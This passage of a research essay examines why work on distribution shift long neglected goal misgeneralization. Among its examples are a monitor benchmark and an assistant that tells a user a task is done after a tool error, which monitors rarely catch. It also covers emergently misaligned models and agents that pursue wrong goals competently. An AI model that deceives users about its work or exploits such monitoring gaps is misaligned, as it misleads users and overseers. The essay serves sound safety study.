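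Consistent error is only weak evidence of a goal, since a thermometer that always reads four degrees high is also consistent. But the decomposition is standard statistics and much older than the 2016 agenda. Researchers could have applied it to shifted data years earlier, so the lack of a metric can't be the whole explanation.

### Systems without separate goals

Most research on distribution shift used classifiers, which only produce labels, so it is hard to say what they are trying to do beyond that. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that lost competence and wrong goals are difficult to separate in supervised learning, where a system learns from labelled examples. An adversarial example may make a classifier malfunction, or the classifier may be competently using a pattern that people can't see. The two failures are easier to separate in reinforcement learning, where capability roughly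 corresponds to understanding how the environment works, and the goal to the reward the agent seeks.

Readers of *2-D Robustness* ran into the same difficulty in the comments. One asked for a capability failure that was not also an objective failure, and another offered a misclassified picture of a panda. The first reader asked why this was not an objective failure, if the objective was to classify pandas accurately. A clearer example was a robot that searches for a plan that scores well on an objective written by its designers. On a new task, the search may be too hard for it. If so, the robot fails at planning, though it still has the right objective.

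This explanation fits the record fairly well up to 2019. Game-playing agents already existed, but Langosco and colleagues note that generalisation in reinforcement learning had historically received little attention, and that agents often overfitted to one environment. They adapted their games from Procgen, a varied set released in 2019. Earlier agents tested in new settings would mostly have lost competence, as in lava world.

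### Tools that depend on doubt or novelty

The field's main tools flag an input when the model is unsure or when the input looks unusual. A system with the wrong goal may be confident in a setting that looks ordinary, so these tools can miss it. Methods that estimate accuracy without labels also cannot detect a model that sorts its inputs perfectly by a definition other than the intended one.

Even perfect detection of unfamiliar inputs would not guarantee correct answers. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) simulated a perfect detector by using the known answers to reject every OOD input and accept every familiar one. It tested this detector with two network designs on 27 OOD datasets. The classifiers still made mistakes on the familiar inputs that the detector accepted. The detector also rejected many inputs that the classifiers had labelled correctly, except when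 the inputs belonged to new classes. The paper warns that good detection scores can therefore give a false sense of safety.

Language models allow a more direct test of whether such tools catch misbehaviour. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained monitors to recognise unsafe conversations, but left seven kinds of misbehaviour out of the training data. They then tested whether adding detectors of unfamiliar conversations helped catch those seven kinds. With a nine-billion-parameter model and the threshold set to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations, the best combination raised the average share caught from 38.8% to 45.7%.

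No method caught even 20% of the insecure code, or of the cases in which an assistant deceived the user about its use of software tools. In one such case, a tool returns an error and the assistant tells the user that the task is done. Only a few words are unusual, so a score averaged over the whole conversation hardly changes. The best combination of methods also flagged nearly all of the harmless conversations that had been translated into Swahili. Detecting unusual text therefore helps somewhat in finding misbehaviour, but it is a poor substitute for recognising the misbehaviour itself.

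These results show what the tools miss, but not why researchers concentrated on such tools. Researchers designed them to find unfamiliar inputs and likely errors, so the field's focus more likely led to the tools initially than the other way around. The tools may then have reinforced that focus, because a researcher using only these tools would have seen few signs of a confident system with the wrong goal.

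### Shared datasets and publication

Leike and colleagues observed that datasets such as ImageNet had sped up research, and that AI safety had no comparable set of tests. A labelled dataset lets any group score its method and compare the result with everyone else's. In their critique of OOD detectors, Li and colleagues describe a "proliferation" of methods that improved results on known benchmarks, although simple scores such as the 2016 baseline often remained competitive.

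This style of research was less suited to studying wrong goals. Leike and colleagues had to write a separate performance function for each game, and warned that an agent tuned to those games would not count as progress. Feng and colleagues argue that if someone published a benchmark of new alignment failures in existing language models, developers would probably train those failures out of the next generation, and the benchmark would soon be out of date. They avoided this problem by training their own monitors on restricted data.

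The evidence for this explanation is circumstantial because it shows what researchers published, not why. Providing a benchmark was also not enough to get researchers to measure wrong goals. The grid games were freely available from 2017, but the first demonstrations of goal misgeneralization came five years later and mainly used a different set of games.

### Whether spurious features are wrong goals

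The field arguably did study wrong goals under another name, although all of these explanations assume that it neglected them. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* describes networks that learn unintended strategies instead of the intended solution. Shah and colleagues say that such cases can count as goal misgeneralization, and give four examples from image classification. A system meant to detect pneumonia had partly learned to recognise the hospital where an X-ray was taken, because some hospitals had sicker patients. Another, built in a controversial attempt to identify criminals by their faces, may have learned to detect smiles. The other two detected rulers instead of tumours and snow instead of wolves.

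The mathematics is also similar. Abdel Sadek and colleagues define the relevant kind of shift as an increase in the share of levels that distinguish the intended goal from the substitute, from α in training to β in deployment. Waterbirds, the 2019 dataset of birds on swapped backgrounds, fits this pattern. The background suggests the wrong label in about 5% of training images (α = 0.05) and in half the images of a set with balanced backgrounds (β = 0.5). The remedies are similar too, since group DRO concentrates on the group of images with the highest loss and minimax regret concentrates on the levels with the highest regret.

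In one example from the 2016 agenda, a cleaning robot does harm competently by using harsh factory chemicals in an office. But Amodei and colleagues attributed such failures to an agent misunderstanding its situation. The example doesn't settle whether the robot wrongly believes that the chemicals are safe in an office or has learned to care only about removing dirt.

The field therefore paid some attention to unintended objectives, but it mostly lacked a way to distinguish them from lost competence and a study of what a capable system does with the wrong objective. A classifier that detects snow doesn't act to create more snow, and its mistakes are limited to wrong labels and whatever people do with them. Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent, however, can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad situations. They suggest that methods for ignoring spurious features might help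 such agents, but accuracy on images doesn't measure how much damage an agent would do.

The definition by Shah and colleagues at least makes the question about classifiers testable by experiment. If a few photographs of wolves on grass are enough to correct the snow detector, it could already recognise wolves and had learned the wrong goal. If it needs about as much training as a new network, it lacked the capability.

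### Whether behaviour can reveal a goal

A more radical doubt is whether behaviour can separate goals from competence at all. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied how a machine might infer what people want from what they do. They describe a person as a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns R into a policy π, the choice of an action in every situation:

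p(R) = π.

Their first theorem states that for any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The proof is short, because one can always choose a planner that ignores the reward and produces π regardless. For example, the delivery robot's trips to the lift fit all of these descriptions:

- It wants to reach the lift and plans well.
- It wants to reach the mailroom and plans badly.
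- It wants to avoid the lift and always picks the worst action for doing so.
- It wants nothing and follows a fixed routine.

Further observation would not help, because the theorem applies even if the observer knows what the robot would do in every situation. Choosing the simplest explanation would not help either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. In any reasonable programming language, the fixed routine is among the simplest explanations, and reversing both the planner and the reward hardly changes the program's length. They also argue, without a formal proof, that the explanation people would find reasonable is more complex, because it has to describe a person's particular biases.

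A reader of *2-D Robustness* asked why, in that case, two dimensions were better than one. The reply was that the result rules out separating them only without further assumptions, and that people usually have other information and can often tell incompetence from bad intentions. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that people make such judgements and often reach the same answer. They conclude that people must share assumptions that do not come from observation.

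With AI systems, researchers can also run experiments. If a different prompt or a little fine-tuning makes a model do the task well, its earlier failure probably wasn't caused by a lack of ability. Emergently misaligned models, for instance, return to mostly good behaviour after brief training on harmless examples. The theorem deals only with the policy, but researchers can also look inside a network, as they did with the maze agent whose internal values tracked the cheese.

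The reply works for most practical cases, but researchers still have to make assumptions about how much fine-tuning would teach a skill instead of revealing one, and about which goals were plausible to begin with. The theorem helps explain why test scores alone could not separate the two failures, but not why so few researchers tried the additional experiments.

### Whether shift is too broad a concept

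Some people in AI safety object that distribution shift is the wrong concept for this danger. Conditions in the real world change all the time, and any catastrophe that never happened in training counts as a shift by definition. They see the system's growing abilities as the source of the danger. Humans, for example, were still in the environment where they evolved when they developed the skills that made them dangerous to other species. They then used those skills to change their environment.

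In a game built by Shah and colleagues, the rules never change, but the agent's own skill creates a new situation. The agent earns a point for each tree it chops down, on a grid with at most ten trees, and trees grow back faster when more of them are standing. It learns continuously, with no separate test. At first it is so clumsy that chopping better always earns it more points. Once skilled, it cuts down nearly all the trees and then earns almost nothing for a long time before it learns to leave some standing. In a version where trees could not grow back once all were gone, the agent cut down every tree.

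Defenders of the concept reply that when a trained model misbehaves in use, usually either it already behaved that way in training and nobody recognised the behaviour as bad, or training did not include a similar enough situation. This distinction is useful to developers, because the first case calls for better evaluation and the second for more varied training. But it doesn't indicate how much harm a failure will do, which depends on what the system can do and what goal it pursues. Using one term for both blurred photographs and an agent that destroys its own forest may also have made it easier to study only cases like the photographs.

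### What changed with language models

Researchers distinguished the two failures in 2019 and named and demonstrated goal misgeneralization in 2022, but the larger body of experiments on misaligned generalization began in 2025 with language models. If the main obstacle had been a missing concept or demonstration, research should have grown sooner.

Capable language models explain the timing better. According to Langosco and colleagues, goal misgeneralization requires skills that survive the shift and a substitute goal that agrees with the intended one in training. Pretraining on a large part of the web gives a model such skills in a very wide range of subjects. When a model gives coherent but malicious advice on a subject outside its fine-tuning data, lost competence is an implausible explanation.

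These models also made measurement easier, because another model can read and grade their answers. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) measures misalignment outside the training data with six evaluations. In one, the grader marks refusals and incoherent, satirical or off-topic answers separately, so they are less likely to count as misaligned. In another, the researchers collect 300 answers to the question "What are your goals?" and grade each one. The answers may not be true, but researchers could not ask an image classifier about its goals.

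The incentives also changed. The first of these evaluations uses the eight questions from the original insecure-code experiment, so other groups can now put the same questions to their own models and compare scores. ImageNet made research on lost accuracy convenient in much the same way.

The type of system therefore seems to have been the main constraint on what researchers could measure. As long as most models broke down on unfamiliar data, it was reasonable to concentrate on lost competence. The evidence is not conclusive, because interest in AI safety and the commercial use of language models grew over the same period and could also explain the timing. Many of the new experiments also train models on bad examples, so they do not study goal misgeneralization in the strict sense. And the type of system doesn't explain why hardly anyone used games to look for wrong goals from 2019 to 2022,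 when suitable games already existed. Framing and publication incentives explain that better.
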